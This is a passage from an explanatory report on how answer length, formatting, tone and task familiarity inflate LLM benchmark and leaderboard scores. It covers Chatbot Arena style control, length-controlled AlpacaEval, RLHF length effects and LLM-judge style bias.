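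Developers can check whether a gain from RL comes from format by scoring the model before and after training with the same relaxed format rules. They can also train a second copy with a reward only for using the required format. Any rise in that copy's strict score shows how much can be gained without rewarding correct answers. But subtracting that rise from the first model's gain can remove a real improvement, because a format that makes the model write out its steps may help it calculate.

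### Fine-tuning every model on the same task

Comparing different models raises a further problem, since one may have practised the kind of task in the test and another may not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose giving all of them the same practice:

1. Collect training data for the type of task in the test, without using the test questions.
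2. Fine-tune every model on the same data for the same number of passes.
3. Test all the models again and compare their scores after this training.

They tried this on 56 base models and compared those from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe adding task-like data to pretraining. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

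where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point on this logarithmic scale at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the lead was small and not statistically significant on either test. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21.

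As a check, the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared when all the copies received further training on the task. The method can therefore cancel an advantage known to come from practice.

Another experiment gives better evidence about format. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees four labelled options and picks one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models were no longer significantly ahead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual form but gained a large one when the researchers presented the questions in MMLU's style. Much of the newer models' advantage on these tests came from being better at answering multiple-choice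 questions rather than from knowing more.

The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to attribute to format, because training on 600,000 maths examples also improves a model's maths. If newer models were better at maths because they had already studied similar problems, training the older models would remove the lead even though the skill was real. The method measures how well models do after equal preparation, but someone choosing a model to use without further training needs to know how well it does now. Extra training may also damage some models' knowledge, as the results of Ye and colleagues suggest.

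The method needs a lot of task data, which may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses RL at test time and needs no separate training set. This version made model rankings on two maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much more alike and left rankings largely unchanged on a pair of tests that already agreed. This suggests that unfamiliarity with a test had hidden some models' ability. The results don't show how many points came from answer format and how many from better reasoning.

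For radiology, equal fine-tuning could make comparisons between models from different developers fairer. Each model would train on the same reports from the test hospital, so none would have an advantage from already knowing the hospital's conventions. But in this form, the method can't measure how much a single model gains from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning the old model on the same X-rays and reports as the new one would produce the new model again.

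Training data without images could avoid this. Developers could extract a list of findings from each of the hospital's reports and train both the old and the new model to turn the lists into reports in the house style. They would then test both models on X-rays. Much of the new model's advantage in wording should disappear, while most of its advantage in reading images should remain. The lists would have to include normal findings and the reason for the exam, or the models could learn to add phrases such as "no pneumothorax" without evidence.

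## Human votes and LLM judges, adjusted for length and formatting

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so developers often compare two models by asking people or an LLM judge which answer is better. Voters may prefer an answer because it is right or because it is long, friendly and neatly laid out. Crowd workers rated ChatGPT's imitators highly even though the imitators matched its style much better than its accuracy. Some leaderboards adjust the votes afterwards, using a regression that estimates how much voters favour features such as length.

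### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, A and B, and votes for one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

log(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B

where P is the probability that a voter prefers A's answer. The left side is the log-odds of a win for A. It is 0 if both models are equally likely to win and about 0.41 if A wins 60% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

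The Bradley–Terry model accounts for opponents' strength, whereas a plain average of wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, A's log-odds against C are 0.81, so A should win 69% of votes against C even if the two have never been compared. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

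### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the website at the time, describes how it added four features to this model. They are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds become

log(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, LMSYS first computed (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens. A 20-token difference therefore has a magnitude of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

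| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

The same calculation applies to a gain from fine-tuning. Suppose voters prefer a fine-tuned model to its earlier version 60% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's answers are one unit higher on all four rescaled features. The gain in log-odds is 0.405. With LMSYS's coefficients, style accounts for 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323 of the gain, or 80%. The remaining 0.082 corresponds to a win rate of 52%, or a lead of 14 rating points instead of 70.

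The regression can estimate the γs because the length and formatting differences between the same two models' answers vary. If A does better against B when its answer is relatively longer, the length coefficient rises. If the fine-tuned model's answers were always longer than the original model's by the same proportion, votes comparing those two models alone couldn't separate the effect of length from that of strength, and the coefficient would have to be estimated from votes on other models.

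### What happened to the rankings

The next table shows some of the overall ranks that LMSYS published. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
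| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment, the small models Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini fell sharply from sixth place, which they had shared with much larger models, while Claude 3 Opus rose six places. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its own table shows the model staying sixth overall and rising only from fourth to third on a subset of hard prompts. The top model stayed first in every version, so style doesn't explain the whole ranking.

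In 2025, Arena extended the adjustment to emoji count and tone. A Google model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

The experimental Llama is a clear case of a company tuning a model for votes. In a statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

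Tone is sometimes part of the request rather than a matter of style. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, and the Arena suspects that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", which a polite answer doesn't fulfill.

### Current practice at two leaderboards

Arena's ratings still use the Bradley–Terry model with style control, according to its *FAQ*. The ranking of models that search the web is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that this ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because Arena had noticed that style affected those votes differently and wanted to study the effects first.

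In May 2026, the Arena began to count votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation with one model. It found two new biases in them and added a term for each. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena doesn't explain the second bias. It may arise because a company's models write alike and voters favour a familiar style.

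Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI adjusts for length and formatting, and also for loading time, because voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. The table shows how some ranks changed.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
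|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 rises four places when the regression adjusts only for formatting, because its answers were often in plain text. This adjustment is reasonable for someone who wants to know how good the answers are apart from their formatting.

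The correction for loading time is harder to defend. A "thinking" model is slow because it reasons before it answers, and Scale AI found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If the extra reasoning improves the answer, the adjustment attributes part of that improvement to loading time and removes it from the model's score.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

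Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge while they are still training a model. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark that uses an LLM judge, has 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each of the model's answers with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

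Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x

The first term is the difference in general quality. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation and φ is the effect of length for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further text. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x. The adjusted win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

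They tested the result by asking models for either concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Win rate, concise | Standard | Detailed | Adjusted, concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Before the adjustment for length, changing one sentence in the prompt to ask for concise or detailed answers moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. After the adjustment, the range was about 10 points. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still rose by 12 points when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones. The regression used for the adjustment may not have removed all of the judge's preference for length, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

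The adjustment also moved an older version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if the developers of those open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Their main evidence that the adjusted scores are better is a higher rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Arena voters favoured long answers too and LMSYS hadn't yet introduced style control. The closer match shows that the judge's rankings became more like human voters' rankings, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate.

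The adjustment also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. Most of the resulting answers were useless, and the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

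### How much of a reward gain is length

Leaderboards and judges matter more when developers train on the same preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the resulting gain was due to length, starting from supervised fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters and using three datasets.

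They sorted the answers from before and after RL into groups by length, each covering 20 tokens. They then computed

gain at equal length = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (Rₖ,after − Rₖ,before)

where Rₖ is the average reward in group k, nₖ is the number of answers in it and N is the total number.

| Dataset | Average length, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
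|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues came close to measuring the style share, which the radiology studies never measured, by dividing one model's gain from post-training into the part that came with longer answers and the part that remained between answers of equal length. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came with longer answers. However, the answers from before and after RL hardly overlapped in length, so few length groups allowed a fair comparison. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, which also kept its answers shorter, 15% of the gain remained at equal length. That share was 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

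They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting models to the SFT models about as often as they preferred models from ordinary RLHF. The win rates on WebGPT were 56% for the length-only reward and 58% for ordinary RLHF, compared with 59% and 58% on Stack and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

On WebGPT, length alone didn't make the judges prefer an answer. The model trained with the length reward wrote only 118 tokens on average, compared with 230 after ordinary RLHF. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the average was 141 tokens but the win rate was 48%. They suggest that training for length, with a penalty for straying from the original model, led to more descriptive answers. Some of that description may have been useful content.

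Another test shows how heavily the reward models relied on length. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. On Stack, it fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that reward model had learned more than length.

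### Training on Arena data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested what a developer can gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, each with a different proportion of Arena conversations in the training data. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

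| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The lack of improvement on MMLU is good evidence that the models didn't learn more facts, but MMLU doesn't measure whether they got better at the coding and problem-solving tasks that Arena users set. Singh and colleagues also didn't adjust the win rates for length or formatting, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from style. Running the AlpacaEval regression on the same answers would give a first estimate.

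Some of the advantage may come from seeing the questions in advance. Of the prompts Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Companies could also benefit without training on the data, by testing several private versions and releasing the one that did best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. To see what this was worth, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.)

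LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims and argues that the bias from choosing the best version disappears quickly as new votes are added. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Willison objected that an earlier reply ignored companies' incentive to submit many versions and hide the weaker scores.

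When a version is chosen for its high vote score, collecting new votes removes the luck from that score but not any advantage from its tone, which new voters will probably like too. Selection by votes can therefore favour style in the same way that RLHF does, and only an adjustment for the relevant style features would reveal it.

The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several unreleased model versions, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with them. Scale AI has a stricter policy and promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings, or similar data from the previous 60 days.

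### Fixed ideas in different styles

Regression is limited to the answers the models happened to write, but an experiment can change the style while holding the content fixed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with SciStyleBench, a test of LLM judges that score research ideas. A language model wrote 15 versions of each of 600 ideas taken from machine-learning conference papers.

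Nine versions keep the idea the same, including the original, a paraphrase, a plain version, and others that are wordy, overconfident or full of claims to novelty. The other six change the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information, either with or without a persuasive style. The test can therefore show whether style affects a judge's assessment and whether the judge can identify a better idea.

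Ji and colleagues used three measures. The first is the average change in score between a restyled version and a simple paraphrase, so lower is better. The second is how often the judge gives the stronger idea a higher score. The third is how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language. The table averages the results for four general-purpose judges over three settings, which differ in how much related literature the judge sees.

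| Method | Change from style | Stronger idea scores higher | Plain strong idea beats persuasive weak idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Judge told to consider the effect of style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes on style from a large language model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes on style from a specially trained model | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

Telling the judge to think about style made almost no difference. Notes from a model trained to describe the style and warn the judge about it helped much more. They mostly helped the judge recognise good ideas, and reduced the effect of style on scores by only about a tenth. Notes from an untrained model nearly doubled the effect of style, probably because judges over-corrected and marked down anything described as persuasive in the notes.

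A judge can also look unbiased because it can't distinguish stronger ideas from weaker ones. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style effect of only 0.078 when given literature from the idea's field, but it didn't score the stronger idea higher in any of the pairs.

The figures for style are probably somewhat too high. One of the five qualities the judges score is clarity, and a judge should change that score when the writing becomes wordy. Clarity also changed most between versions, by 1.185 on average. If the averages cover the same cases, leaving clarity out would lower the style effect of ordinary judging from 0.566 to about 0.41. Human reviewers also checked a sample of 240 rewrites meant to change only style, and found that 7.5% had changed the substance. For the version with the most hype, 12.5% had.

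Even so, the experiment shows that style control on the Arena would miss any effect of overconfidence. An overconfident version of an idea needn't be longer or contain more lists, so a regression that adjusts only for length and formatting would count any advantage from its confidence as better substance.

### When length carries content

LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment is observational. Nobody assigned answers to be long or short, and a model may write more when it has more information to give. In LMSYS's example, explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression then attributes some of the reasoning's effect to length.

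In the earlier example, suppose only 0.10 of the length coefficient of 0.249 reflects a preference for long answers, and the other 0.149 reflects the useful detail they tend to contain. The correct adjustment would then remove 0.174 from the fine-tuned model's lead instead of 0.323. Its adjusted win rate would be 56% rather than 52%, and style would account for 43% of the gain rather than 80%.

LMSYS's regression may overstate the effect of length on Arena votes, since Reber and colleagues found that double rewriting shrank the apparent effect of length on reward models. The size of the error is unknown, because human voters may behave differently from reward models and the regression already allows for differences in model strength. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would measure the effect directly.

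This problem would be worse in radiology, because a regression on radiologists' votes would penalise the length of both pertinent negatives and routine ones.

The opposite error comes from unmeasured features, whose effects remain in the model's estimated strength as if they came from content. The Arena first adjusted for length and formatting, then found effects of tone and emojis, and later of position and company. Flattery, hedging and false confidence could have similar effects. A developer who trains on votes can raise a model's score through any of these features, including those that no leaderboard adjusts for.

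Supporters of style control can reply that using an unadjusted rating requires a stronger assumption, that style has no effect at all. The adjustment also takes little work, and anyone can see how much it changes the ratings. These are good reasons to publish both ratings, as LMSYS did, and to treat a lead that remains after several different adjustments as more reliable, but they are weaker reasons to treat the adjusted rating as a measure of content.

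### Preference and correctness after the adjustment

Even perfectly adjusted for style, ratings would still measure preference rather than correctness. Voters can only reward correct answers if they can recognize them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Adjusting for length would reduce the penalty for short answers, but it wouldn't help raters notice factual errors.

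*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a collection of direct tests of world knowledge, safety and instruction following. The preferences didn't correlate with any of the three, and the judges prioritized style over factuality and safety. A higher win rate after fine-tuning is therefore little reason to assume that a model has become more accurate or safer.

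Wu and Aji propose rating each model separately on several qualities, such as accuracy and language. This significantly improved LLM judges' ratings, most of all on factual accuracy. It didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, perhaps because a separate question about accuracy doesn't help people who can't check the facts.
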